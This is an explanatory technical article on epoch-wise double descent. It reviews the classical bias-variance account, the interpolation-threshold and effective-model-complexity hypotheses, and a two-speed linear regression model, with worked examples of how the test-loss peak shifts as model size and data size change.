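# Epoch-wise double descent: when test loss first peaks during training, and how the peak moves with model and data size

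## Double descent in model size and in training time

In double descent, a machine-learning model's error on data it has not seen falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows or trains for longer. Researchers call the pattern model-wise double descent when the model grows, and epoch-wise double descent when a single model trains for longer. (An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.) The timing of the epoch-wise peak can change with the size of the model and the amount of data, and the direction of the change is a clue to what causes the peak. Model-wise double descent drew wide attention first, and one leading explanation of epoch-wise double descent extends it.

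### Loss, error and the U-shaped curve

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a classifier might sort small photographs by the kind of object they show. Its training set is a collection of photographs with their correct answers, called labels. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss, which is a penalty averaged over training examples. The test loss is the same average over examples kept out of training. Error is a cruder measure than loss because it is only the share of examples the model classifies wrongly.

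Test error is an all-or-nothing count of mistakes. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) explains that such a count is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a more tractable substitute, the loss. A common loss for classifiers is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If there are two classes and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4, its prediction is wrong and the loss is about 0.92. If further training lowers that probability to 0.01, the prediction is still wrong, but the loss rises to about 4.6. Test loss can therefore rise while test error stays the same, because the model becomes more confident in the same mistakes, and the two can peak at different times.

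Overfitting is what happens when a model fits the accidents of its training set along with the real pattern. Training loss keeps falling and test loss goes up. The standard account of why comes from statistics, and Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, set it out for neural networks. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample D of the same size. Write f_D(x) for the prediction that results at an input x, f̄(x) for the average of those predictions, and g(x) for the best possible prediction. Then the average squared distance from the best prediction splits exactly in two:

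$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_D(x)-g(x))^2\big]=\big(\bar f(x)-g(x)\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_D(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]$$

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far off the model is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much its predictions vary from one sample to the next.

In one illustration, Geman and his co-authors scatter 100 points around a smooth curve, with random noise of standard deviation 0.2. Joining the dots gives a fit with no bias at the data points, but it copies all the noise, so its variance there is the variance of the noise, 0.04. A curve chosen without looking at the data has no variance but probably a lot of bias. Network size involves a similar trade-off. A network with a single hidden unit can express few functions and is probably biased, while one with enough units can pass through every data point but risks high variance. Test error plotted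 against size should therefore form a U, with the best model somewhere in the middle. Geman and his co-authors also remarked in parentheses that incomplete training may reduce the variance of a large network, so training time was already a candidate in 1992 for a second way to control the same trade-off.

### Past the point of exact fit

By the late 2010s, people routinely trained networks until they fitted the training set perfectly, and the networks still predicted well, contrary to what the U-shaped curve of test error would suggest. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) proposed that the U is real but is only the left-hand part of a longer curve. Fitting the training data exactly is called interpolation, and the smallest model size that allows it is the interpolation threshold. Test error peaks at this threshold,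 then falls again as the model grows, often to below the bottom of the U.

Belkin and colleagues' cleanest experiment trained a random Fourier features model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each feature is a wave of random direction and frequency across the space of images. The waves stay fixed and training chooses only their coefficients, so the number of features, N, directly measures model size. For each N, they computed the least-squares fit. When N exceeded the number of training images, many exact fits existed, and they chose the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients). As N increased, test error first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, exactly the number of training images, where the model had no predictive ability as a classifier. With more features, test error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum.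 The norm of the coefficients also peaked at N = 10,000.

A model barely large enough to fit its training data predicts badly because the training procedure has no choice of fit. With as many coefficients as examples, there are as many unknowns as equations, and in general exactly one solution, however wild. The smallest case is a straight line through two points, which determine its two parameters. If the points are at x = 1.00 and x = 1.01, and noise sets their labels to 0 and 1, the line has a slope of 100 and predicts 100 at x = 2. Belkin and colleagues argue that, near the threshold, a random-feature model has to fit the data using features that are absent from the data or only faintly present in it, which requires enormous coefficients.

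*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) gives the same intuition for deep networks, that at the threshold there is effectively one model that fits, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels destroys its overall structure. The paper supports this with an experiment in which averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped a lot near the threshold, as one would expect if each network's errors depend heavily on chance differences in its training.

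The second half of the account concerns why still larger models do better. *Fit without fear* (2021), a later survey by Mikhail Belkin, gives the simplest version of the argument. A larger model that contains a smaller one can reproduce any of its exact fits by setting the extra coefficients to zero, and it has many other exact fits as well. The smallest norm among the larger model's exact fits therefore cannot exceed the smallest norm among the smaller model's. If a small norm goes with a smooth function, and smooth functions predict well, then more parameters should give better predictions. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a toy example of ten data points. A fit with 40 random features is jagged and has a (rescaled) norm of about 695, while a fit with 4,000 features looks smooth and has a norm of about 159.

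The inequality is certain, but the explanation also requires that small norm be the right preference for the problem and that training find the small-norm fit. For linear models, the second condition is a theorem. Gradient descent that starts from zero only adds up multiples of the training inputs, and the only exact fit it can reach that way is the one with the smallest norm. For ordinary neural networks, Belkin and colleagues had a lot of experimental evidence and some theory. *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) derived the curve mathematically in two simple settings. The peak was close to where the number of features equals the number of examples, but the curve only sometimes fell towards its overall minimum beyond the peak.

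Neural networks with trainable features behaved similarly. On 4,000 MNIST digits, a network with one hidden layer reached its interpolation threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. This parameter count equals the number of examples times the number of classes. The same rule explains why the peak is easy to miss on other datasets. ImageNet, a photograph collection with about a million examples and a thousand classes, might require a billion parameters for interpolation, more than many of the networks trained on it at the time had. Large language models are an exception for a different reason. Dar and colleagues point out that these models are often trained on their text only once or a few times and need not come close to fitting it.

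The horizontal axis in Belkin's curve is model size, not training time, and each point is a separate model at the end of its training. The random-feature fits were computed directly, without a training run. The neural networks trained for up to 6,000 epochs, but the plot shows only their final results. Belkin and colleagues list early stopping, which halts training when test performance no longer improves, among the reasons people had not noticed the peak. Extending the account to training time requires the premise that training for longer is like having a bigger model. Nakkiran and colleagues supplied that premise with their notion of effective model complexity, the largest number of samples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. The premise is plausible but does not follow from the 2018 experiments.

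### Earlier peaks

Belkin and colleagues (2019) suggested in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that double descent "may have been historically overlooked", partly because classical statistics worked with small, fixed sets of features and partly because most methods smoothed the peak away. A letter to the same journal, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), disputed the point and traced the pattern back to 1989, when Vallet and co-workers found it in classifiers fitted to artificial data by smallest-norm linear regression. Opper and co-workers followed with a theoretical result in 1990, and in 2000 Robert Duin published curves on real data that look much like those of 2018.

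In the 1989 curves, Vallet's group held the model fixed and varied the number of examples n. The physicists who took up the subject often plotted error against the ratio n/N, and the peak sits where that ratio is 1. For random features, this means that doubling the number of examples doubles the number of features at which the model-wise peak occurs. This rule doesn't involve training time, so by itself it doesn't determine whether more data should make an epoch-wise peak come earlier or later.

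*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), by Cory Stephenson and Tyler Lee, says that early work tied the peak to the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. Directions with very little variation cause trouble for the same reason that two points at nearly the same x did for the straight line. Loog and colleagues also noted that the peak is not universal. In some of the old studies, a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest gap, improved steadily.

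The letter is right on the narrow question of priority, and *Fit without fear* acknowledges that researchers had already observed the pattern in linear models. But Loog and colleagues also granted that the newer findings go well beyond linear regression, to two-layer networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). The published answer, *Reply to Loog et al* (2020), is subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon".

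Research on how test error changes during training has a separate and less well-known history. Chauvin (1990), in *Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks*, analysed linear networks under gradient descent and found that error on new data might "weave" up and down during long training, depending on the initial weights. Baldi and Chauvin (1991), in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, showed that under certain assumptions, and with small enough initial weights, the test curve has a single minimum and hence one best time to stop. Otherwise, its shape depends critically on the initial weights and the noise.

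*Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2024) cites the 1991 paper as an early observation of epoch-wise double descent and points out that it can occur without more parameters than examples. This is hard to reconcile with the interpolation account. A linear model with fewer parameters than examples generally cannot fit noisy data exactly however long it trains, so it has no interpolation threshold to cross, yet its test loss can fall, rise and fall again. At least some epoch-wise peaks must therefore have another cause. The main candidate is that gradient descent learns some patterns in the data early and others late, so the model overfits to each at a different time.

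### Which point moved, and in what unit

An epoch-wise test curve has three landmarks. The first minimum is the lowest point before the curve first rises. The first peak is the highest point between that minimum and the second descent, where the curve falls again. The second descent spans a stretch of training, so timing it requires a convention, such as using the moment when the curve drops back below its first minimum, although some curves never drop that far.

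The first minimum, the first peak and the recovery need not move together. In an invented example, a model reaches its first minimum at step 2,000 and its first peak at step 8,000. With more data, the minimum comes at step 4,000 and the peak stays at step 8,000, but the second descent is steep enough that the loss falls back below its first minimum in half the time. Someone who timed the start of overfitting would report that more data delays it, while someone who timed the recovery would report that more data speeds it up. Both might write that "the peak moved", although it still occurs at the same step. The peak may well have become lower, but its height is a separate question from its timing, as is the choice between test loss and test error.

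Training time can be measured in steps or epochs. A step is one update of the parameters, and in most training each step uses only a small batch of examples. An epoch therefore contains as many steps as there are batches in the training set. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images. With a batch size of 128, these form 390 full batches and one batch of 80 images, so an epoch is 391 steps. With only 10,000 training images and the same batch size, an epoch is 79 steps.

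Suppose the first peak comes at step 7,900 with both training sets. That is epoch 100 on the small set and just past epoch 20 on the large one. A plot against epochs would show the peak about five times earlier with more data, even though the number of updates before it is the same. If both peaks instead come at epoch 100, a plot against epochs shows no shift, but a plot against steps shows the peak delayed from step 7,900 to step 39,100 on the large set.

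The limit on a training run also depends on whether time is measured in epochs or steps. Nakkiran and colleagues trained some networks for 4,000 epochs and others for 500,000 steps. At batch size 128, 500,000 steps is about 1,280 epochs on 50,000 images but more than 6,300 epochs on 10,000. If runs on these two datasets have the same number of steps, their epochs differ about fivefold, and vice versa, so a late peak can appear in one run but fall beyond the end of the other. Step counts are also hard to compare between runs with different learning rates or batch sizes. In plain gradient descent, a learning rate (the multiplier on each update) ten times as large moves the parameters ten times as far for the same gradient, and changing the batch size changes how noisy each update is.

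If models of different sizes train on the same data with the same batch size, they all take the same number of steps per epoch. A peak that comes earlier in epochs therefore also comes earlier in steps, although each step of a larger model takes more computation. Full-batch training also removes the ambiguity between epochs and steps, because every step uses all the examples and one step is one epoch whatever the size of the training set.

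## Residual networks on mislabelled images

Nakkiran and colleagues named epoch-wise double descent in 2019, and many later researchers have repeated or disputed their experiments. In their main experiments, they deliberately mislabelled some of the training photographs and trained networks of many sizes for a very long time. The results are good evidence that larger networks reach the peak earlier. Their theory also implies that more data delays the peak, but they did not measure that.

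### The networks and the labels

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s, which are image classifiers built from blocks of filters, with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. Each layer in the first of the network's four groups has k filters, and this number doubles from group to group, up to 8k. They varied the width k, which is 64 in a standard ResNet18, and kept the number of layers fixed.

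The training set was CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten classes. At 20% label noise, each photograph had a one-in-five chance of getting a random wrong label. The researchers drew the wrong labels once, before training, so a frog labelled as a truck kept that label for the whole run, and a network could eventually memorise it. They also shifted and mirrored the images at random during training, and every altered copy kept the label of its original.

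Every ResNet in the main series trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size of each parameter separately. Training used a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128, and lasted up to 4,000 epochs, or about 1.56 million steps. It did not use weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or dropout (switching off random units), two common defences against overfitting.

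The plots show test error, not test loss. Most use correct test labels, but one uses test labels with the same noise as the training set. This noise changes the height of the peak but not its timing. With ten classes and a noise level of p, a network with error E on correct labels has an expected error of p + (1 − 10p/9)E on noisy ones. At 15% noise, that is 0.15 + 0.83E, which peaks at the same epoch as E.

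### Three kinds of curve

At 20% label noise, the shape of the test curve depended on the network's width. In small networks, which never came close to fitting the training set, test error kept falling throughout. Medium-sized networks reached near-zero training error only at the end of the run, and their test error fell and then rose. In large networks, test error fell, rose around the time they fitted the training set, and then fell again. In some runs with 10% label noise, test error ended below its first minimum, so stopping when it began to rise would have produced a worse network.

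These categories depend on the length of the run. When a curve is U-shaped after 4,000 epochs, the plots don't show whether a second descent would follow with more training or the network is too small to have one however long it trains.

Nakkiran and colleagues plotted all the runs on one grid, with network width on the horizontal axis, epochs on the vertical axis and colour showing test error. A vertical line follows one network through training, and a horizontal line compares networks of different sizes after equal training (OpenAI, 2019). Either line can cross the same ridge of high test error, which lies where the networks are barely able to fit the training set. The epoch axis is logarithmic, so epochs 1,000 to 4,000 take up the same space as epochs 10 to 40.

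The peak comes earlier in training for wider networks. Medium-sized networks reach it only near the end of the run, while large ones pass it early enough to have a long second descent. All the networks used the same training set, batch size and learning rate, so the peak comes earlier in steps as well as in epochs. The text of the paper gives no peak epoch for any width, so the grid shows the direction of the shift but not its rate.

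### Where the peak was missing

The paper also covers five-layer convolutional networks (CNNs), which are simpler image classifiers, and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. It covers translation too, using Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The ResNets and Transformers below were trained with Adam, and the CNNs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), plain gradient descent on small batches.

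| Data and network | Added label noise | Peak over model size | Peak over epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10%, 15%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer CNN | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer CNN | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer CNN | none | yes | no |
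| Translation, Transformers | none | yes | no |

The last column shows an epoch-wise peak in every setting with at least 10% added label noise and in none without added noise. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) also used label noise to induce epoch-wise double descent, which disappeared when they removed the noise.

Nakkiran and colleagues see random labels as a stand-in for any mismatch between the true pattern and the functions that a network can represent, so they believe the effect is not fundamentally about noise. If the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complicated for any of the networks to learn, a perfect classifier could get every label right, but the networks would behave exactly as they do with random labels. This argument is reasonable for model-wise double descent, which occurred in some settings without added noise. It has less support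 for the epoch-wise form, because CIFAR-100 and translation were hard enough to produce a peak over model size with no added noise, but not over epochs.

Those cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that training for longer is like having a bigger model. If the two were interchangeable, a setting with a peak over training time should usually also have one over model size, and vice versa.

### Effective model complexity

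To extend Belkin's account to training time, Nakkiran and colleagues defined complexity for a whole training procedure T. A procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training. It takes a set S of labelled examples and returns a trained classifier, T(S). For a data distribution D and a tolerance ε, the effective model complexity is

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T)=\max\{\,n \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))]\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

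To find a network's complexity after a given number of epochs, one would draw n examples, train the network on them for that many epochs, and measure its error on those same examples. The complexity is the largest n for which this training error, averaged over many draws, is at most ε. Suppose a network has a complexity of 20,000 after 100 epochs and 60,000 after 1,000 epochs. With 50,000 training images, it crosses the interpolation threshold somewhere between those two epochs.

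The hypothesis depends on how this complexity compares with the actual number of training examples, n. If the complexity is sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than n, any change to the procedure that raises it will lower test error. If the two are roughly equal, raising the complexity may lower or raise test error. A large network that trains for long enough passes through all three regimes in a single run, and its test error can rise only when the complexity is roughly equal to n.

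Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is informal. They have no principled way to choose ε and use 0.1, and they do not define "sufficiently" smaller or larger. The width of the critical interval, the range around n in which more complexity can hurt, depends on both the data and the training procedure, but they do not fully understand how.

A tolerance of ε = 0.1 allows 5,000 mistakes on the 50,000 labels. At 20% noise, about 10,000 labels are wrong, so a network that has fitted every correct label and half of the wrong ones has reached the threshold. At 10% noise, only about 5,000 labels are wrong, so a network can reach the threshold by fitting all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. If networks learn the correct labels first, the same ε puts the threshold halfway through memorising the noise in the 20% experiment and before memorisation starts in the 10% experiment.

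Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, later measured effective model complexity directly. They trained a network on a small sample and, if it classified every training example correctly, retrained it from scratch on a larger one, until it failed. Accepting 98% accuracy instead of 100% made no significant difference. But they checked that every run had reached a minimum of the training loss, so that short training could not limit the fit. Epoch-wise double descent occurs before training reaches such a minimum, while training error is still falling, and a looser tolerance can then move the threshold to a considerably earlier epoch.

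The vagueness also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. It allows test error to rise near the threshold but does not require it to, so the noise-free settings with no epoch-wise peak do not contradict it. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* still reports some tension with the hypothesis's generality, because it presents a training procedure that removes the peak.

### What the hypothesis implies about timing

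Write E(w, s) for the effective model complexity of a network of width w after s steps. The hypothesis puts the peak near the step s* at which complexity equals the number of training examples:

$$E(w,s^*)=n$$

If complexity grows smoothly with both width and training time, differentiating this equation gives the direction of both shifts:

$$\frac{\partial s^*}{\partial n}=\frac{1}{\partial E/\partial s}>0,\qquad \frac{\partial s^*}{\partial w}=-\frac{\partial E/\partial w}{\partial E/\partial s}<0$$

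With more data, the network has to train for longer before its complexity reaches n, so the peak comes later. A wider network has a higher complexity at every step, so its peak comes earlier. Evan Hubinger made the same point about data in his 2019 post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, writing that more data raises the model capacity or the number of epochs needed to reach zero training error.

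Hubinger stated the prediction in epochs, but it is more likely to hold in steps, because more data can make a peak come later in steps but earlier in epochs. Suppose a network trained on 10,000 images with a batch size of 128 crosses the threshold at epoch 200, which is step 15,800. If it needs three times as many steps with 50,000 images, it crosses at step 47,400, which is only about epoch 121. The peak comes later in epochs as well only if five times the data requires more than five times the steps.

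The definition does not specify whether to count steps or epochs, because a training procedure can fix either. If the number of steps is fixed, a larger training set should be harder to fit, since each example appears in fewer updates. If the number of epochs is fixed, each example appears just as often and the network gets more updates in total, so a larger set need not be harder to fit. It probably is harder when many labels are wrong, because the network has to memorise more wrong labels and cannot infer one from another.

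The derivation also concerns the threshold, and the peak only has to be near it. If the critical interval is wide, a small change in width or data could move the threshold one way and the peak the other without contradicting the hypothesis. The hypothesis also doesn't determine how long the test curve rises between its first minimum and its first peak.

### What the experiments timed

The grid of widths and epochs supports the prediction about model size. Other runs, with the model and data fixed, support the link between the peak and the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, using three optimisers (Adam, SGD, and SGD with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next), each with three learning-rate schedules and several starting rates. Double descent occurred reliably, and the peak shifted with the point at which the network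 fitted the training set.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a higher learning rate speeds up nearly everything in training. Even if the peak came from the network learning some patterns earlier than others, and not from the threshold, a higher rate would bring forward both the peak and the moment of exact fit. Separating the two explanations would require a change that shifts the moment of exact fit without affecting when the network learns real patterns, or the reverse.

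The experiments on the amount of data measured how the peak shifts along the axis of model size, rather than training time. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer CNNs of many widths on CIFAR-10 training sets of different sizes and compared their test error at the end of training. More data lowered the curve of test error against width but also moved its peak towards wider networks. For some widths the two effects cancelled, and even four times as many images did not help. The group also trained translation Transformers on 4,000 and on 18,000 samples for 80,000 steps. The peak in test loss again moved towards larger models with more data, and for some model sizes the larger training set gave a higher test loss.

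None of this shows when an epoch-wise peak occurs. The threshold depends on width, training time and the number of examples. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted width against epochs and width against the number of examples, but neither the paper nor its appendix plots epochs against the number of examples at a fixed width, which would have shown how the timing of the peak changes with the amount of data.

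The closest evidence is in the appendix, which plots test loss during training on 4,000 and 18,000 translation samples. The plots are meant to show that more data always helps if training stops at the best moment. The summary table marks the translation runs as having no epoch-wise double descent, so they have no first peak to time. The table leaves the epoch-wise entry blank for the CNNs trained on different amounts of data. No epoch-wise peak is therefore reported for any of the experiments that varied the amount of data.

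One can still infer a direction from the two existing plots. More data requires a wider network to fit it in the same time, and a narrower network takes longer to fit the same data. So at a fixed width, more data should take longer to fit. This inference is sound for training error, but applying it to the peak in test error assumes that the peak stays at the threshold however one reaches it. The missing measurement would have tested that assumption.

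### A repeat without the usual aids

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, repeated the experiment in a simpler setup. They trained plain convolutional networks of every width from 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. They used no data augmentation and no batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to keep training stable. The optimiser was SGD with momentum, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001 after a short warm-up. They trained each network for 4,000 epochs with three random seeds and saved 72 snapshots during training.

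The interpolation threshold was at width 15. Wider networks showed epoch-wise double descent in test error. In narrower networks, neither test error nor training loss fell within the 4,000 epochs, whereas small ResNets in the earlier experiments improved steadily. The lack of a second descent below the threshold therefore seems consistent across experiments, but whether small networks improve at all depends on the set-up.

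The threshold width of 15 also depends on the length of training. It applies to runs of 4,000 epochs, and the hypothesis implies that it would be higher for shorter runs. Gamba and colleagues held the training set fixed and reported which widths had a peak, but not the epoch of each peak. Their result is therefore evidence about whether a network has a peak within a given run, and only indirectly about how fast the peak moves as networks grow.

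They also trained ResNet18s with Adam and data augmentation. The threshold was at width 18, and the peak over model size came at a slightly smaller width. They noticed the same mismatch in earlier work and suggested that width may control model size too coarsely for the two to line up. The peak can miss the threshold slightly even in the experiments that best fit the hypothesis.

### Why further training would repair the fit

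Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had doubted that double descent was real, but wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2019) that these experiments had changed his mind. He still rejected the paper's intuitive explanation, which was that only one fit is available at the threshold, while beyond it the training procedure can select a better one from among many. Shah argued that whatever causes this selection operates throughout training, so it should already have steered the network towards a good fit by the time the network reaches the threshold.

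Shah then tried to save the account by counting the directions in which the parameters could move without raising training error. Each training example rules out one such direction. When there are as many parameters as examples, none are left. A larger model has some left over, and its parameters can move along them towards a simpler fit. This could explain why test error falls again as models grow or training sets shrink. It does much less to explain the effect of training time, because the numbers of parameters and examples stay the same throughout a run.

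In a comment on Hubinger's post, Shah made the point with linear regression. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 1) and there are two training inputs, (−1, 3) and (0, 1). Their correct labels are 2 and 1, but noise changes them to 3 and 0. The only exact fit to the noisy labels is (−3, 0), which is far from the true coefficients. Further training cannot improve on it, because there is no other exact fit.

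Extra coefficients do not make training repair a bad fit either. With them, gradient descent from zero moves towards the exact fit with the smallest norm. If the learning rate is small enough, the norm only grows along the way, so training never reaches an exact fit with a large norm and then shrinks it. The norm therefore has no peak during training like the one in Belkin's random-feature models as they grew. Shah wrote that, for a neural network, the account would mean that training first memorises the noise in one way and then "fixes" the weights to memorise it in another way that generalises better. He could not rule this out but found it "rather implausible".

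The authors proposed no mechanism. OpenAI's summary attributes the second descent to an implicit bias of SGD, meaning a tendency of the algorithm to reach some fits rather than others, "for reasons we don't yet understand". The hypothesis can still be right about where the peak occurs without explaining why test error falls afterwards.

Their best answer is probably that the bias stays constant while its influence grows. While a network still gets many training examples wrong, those mistakes dominate its updates, and a weak bias toward simpler functions makes little difference. Once the network fits nearly everything, the mistakes contribute less, and the bias can move the parameters in directions that leave the fit intact. A wide network has such directions from the start but needs time to move along them, and each step brings more exact fits within reach. On this view, Shah's spare directions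 can still explain the epoch-wise peak.

Two findings give the answer some support. The five-layer CNNs still had an epoch-wise peak when Nakkiran and colleagues trained them with weight decay, so a constant, explicit penalty on large parameters does not prevent one. Gamba and colleagues measured how sharply the loss at each training image changes when the image changes slightly. In networks past the threshold width, this sharpness rose and fell during training much as test error did, as one would expect if a jagged fit gave way to a smoother one.

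Sharpness can also fall late in training just because the network has become more confident. When a classifier becomes almost certain of a training label, the loss there is close to zero, and its slope tends to shrink too. Gamba and colleagues guarded against this in their comparison of model sizes by also measuring sharpness at increasing distances from the training images, but their epoch-wise measurements used only the training images.

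Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, present evidence against the idea that the second descent comes from the network settling on a more stable fit. Theoretical work on model-wise double descent typically finds that variance rises to a peak and then falls as models grow. But in the five-layer CNN of the original experiments, Heckel and Yilmaz found that variance kept rising with training time. If so, the second descent has to come from a fall in bias, which suggests that the network is still learning something real about the images late in training.

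## Linear regression with a fast and a slow feature

Heckel and Yilmaz attribute epoch-wise double descent to gradient descent learning different parts of a model at different speeds. A fast part improves the predictions early and then overfits, while a slow part is still improving them. They worked this out for linear regression, where a short formula describes the whole test curve and can be used to calculate how more data moves the peak.

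### One U-shaped curve per feature

In their model, every example has several independent Gaussian features. A feature has a scale s (its standard deviation) and a true weight θ. The label is the weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance σ². The learner is a linear model whose weights all start at zero, and it trains by full-batch gradient descent on the mean squared error over n examples. When n is much larger than the number of features, the test loss after t steps is close to σ² plus one term for each feature:

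$$U(t)=s^2\theta^2(1-\eta s^2)^{2t}+v\big(1-(1-\eta s^2)^t\big)^2,\qquad v=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here η is the step size, and (1 − ηs²)^t is the share of a weight's initial distance from its final value that remains after t steps. This share shrinks by a fraction ηs² at each step, so the weight of a feature with twice the scale converges about four times as fast.

The first term is the squared bias. It adds s²θ² to the test loss when the feature's weight is zero, and it shrinks as the weight approaches its true value.

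The second term is the variance. In any finite training set, the noise correlates slightly with each feature by chance, and a fully trained weight fits this correlation. On average, this adds v to the test loss, whatever the feature's scale. The correlation tends to shrink with more examples, which is why v is the noise variance divided by n. The constant σ² is the noise in the test labels, which no model can predict.

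The first term only falls and the second only rises. Their sum is U-shaped, with its minimum at

$$t_{\min}=\frac{\ln(1+s^2\theta^2/v)}{-\ln(1-\eta s^2)}\approx\frac{\ln(1+s^2\theta^2/v)}{\eta s^2}$$

Double descent requires at least two such curves added together. It can occur if the fast feature has finished overfitting while the slow feature's error is still falling. The model has far fewer weights than examples, so it has no interpolation threshold.

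### A worked example

Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate the formula with two features and a step size of 0.05. The fast feature has a scale of 1 and a true weight of 1.5. The slow one has a scale of 0.15 and a true weight of 10. Each contributes 2.25 to the variance of the labels, but the fast weight closes 5% of its remaining distance at each step and the slow weight only about 0.11%.

The table below applies the formula to these values, first with v = 2, which is large enough to make the bump easy to see, and then with v = 1, which corresponds to twice as many examples. Heckel and Yilmaz did not publish these results. The losses leave out the constant σ².

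| Point on the test-loss curve | v = 2 | v = 1 (twice the data) |
|---|---|---|
| First minimum | step 16 (loss 3.23) | step 27 (loss 2.82) |
| First peak | step 76 (loss 3.83) | step 58 (loss 2.88) |
| Return to the level of the first minimum | step 351 | step 92 |
| Second minimum | step 670 (loss 3.06) | step 1,047 (loss 1.69) |

Doubling the data delays the first minimum by 11 steps but makes the peak come 18 steps earlier. The loss recovers almost four times sooner, and the second minimum comes much later. After the second minimum, the slow feature overfits too, and the loss climbs towards 2v.

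The bump also shrinks, from a rise of 0.60 to 0.06. As v falls further, the first minimum and the peak move closer together until they meet a little after step 40, when v is about 0.73. Reaching that v takes about 2.7 times as much data as in the first column. With even more data, the test loss falls steadily until the second minimum. If v is instead raised to 4, the second descent is too shallow to bring the test loss back below the first minimum.

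In this example, a peak therefore appears only if there is enough noise. This is consistent with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, whose networks showed epoch-wise peaks only with added label noise.

### Why more data brings the peak forward

At the peak, the damage from the fast feature's overfitting exactly balances the gain from the slow feature's learning. An approximate formula for the timing follows from comparing the two rates. Use the subscript 1 for the fast feature and 2 for the slow one. By the time of the peak, the fast weight is nearly at its final value, so its curve rises by about 2ηs₁²v(1 − ηs₁²)^t per step. The slow weight has barely moved, so its curve falls by about 2ηs₂² · s₂²θ₂² per step. Setting the two equal gives

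$$t_{\text{peak}}\approx\frac{1}{\eta s_1^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s_1^2\,v}{s_2^2\cdot s_2^2\theta_2^2}\right)$$

For the example, this gives step 74 with v = 2 and step 60 with v = 1, close to the exact 76 and 58. Doubling the data halves v, which moves the peak earlier by ln 2/(ηs₁²), or about 14 steps. With more data, there is less noise for the fast feature to fit, so its overfitting sooner becomes too slow to cancel the slow feature's steady improvement.

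Under the effective model complexity hypothesis, more data should instead delay the peak, because the model needs longer to fit the data. In this example, more data does delay the first minimum, so someone who timed only that minimum might take the delay as support for the hypothesis, even though the model has no interpolation threshold.

Training here is full-batch, so a step and an epoch are the same thing. If training used small batches of a fixed size instead, and we ignore the extra noise, the peaks and minima would come at about the same steps as before, but doubling the data would double the number of steps in each epoch. The first minimum on the larger set, at step 27, would then come at the same point in epochs as step 13.5 on the smaller set, which is earlier than the smaller set's first minimum at step 16. Measured in epochs, every row of the table would show an earlier time with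 more data.

The number of examples n affects the curve only through v = σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. Halving σ² therefore moves every landmark on the curve exactly as doubling n does, so we cannot tell from a shift in the peak alone whether the labels are less noisy or more numerous.

The predicted effect of model size depends on whether a larger model has more fast features or more slow ones. If the noise stays the same, the approximation predicts that doubling the number of fast features of the same kind moves the peak ln 2/(ηs₁²) steps later, while doubling the number of slow features moves it earlier by the same amount. In the experiments on mislabelled images, larger networks reach the peak earlier. The two-speed account can explain this, for instance if extra width makes the slow patterns easier to learn, but it could also have explained a later peak.

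### How far the formula can be trusted

The two-feature example needs an unrealistic amount of noise. With 1,000 training examples, v = 2 means a noise variance of 2,000, while the two features together contribute a variance of only 4.5. The formula also averages over possible training sets. With only two features, the noise in a particular training set could move a single run far from that average.

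Both problems are less severe when many features share each speed. Heckel and Yilmaz simulated a model with 700 features and 4,200 examples. Of the features, 600 had a scale of 1 and a true weight of 1, and the other 100 had a scale of 0.1 and a true weight of 10. Averaged over 100 runs, the actual test loss followed the formula's shape but was slightly higher, and the match improved with 7,000 examples. According to the formula, the test loss with 4,200 examples has a bump once the noise variance exceeds about 345. This is roughly half the variance of the signal, which is high but no longer implausible.

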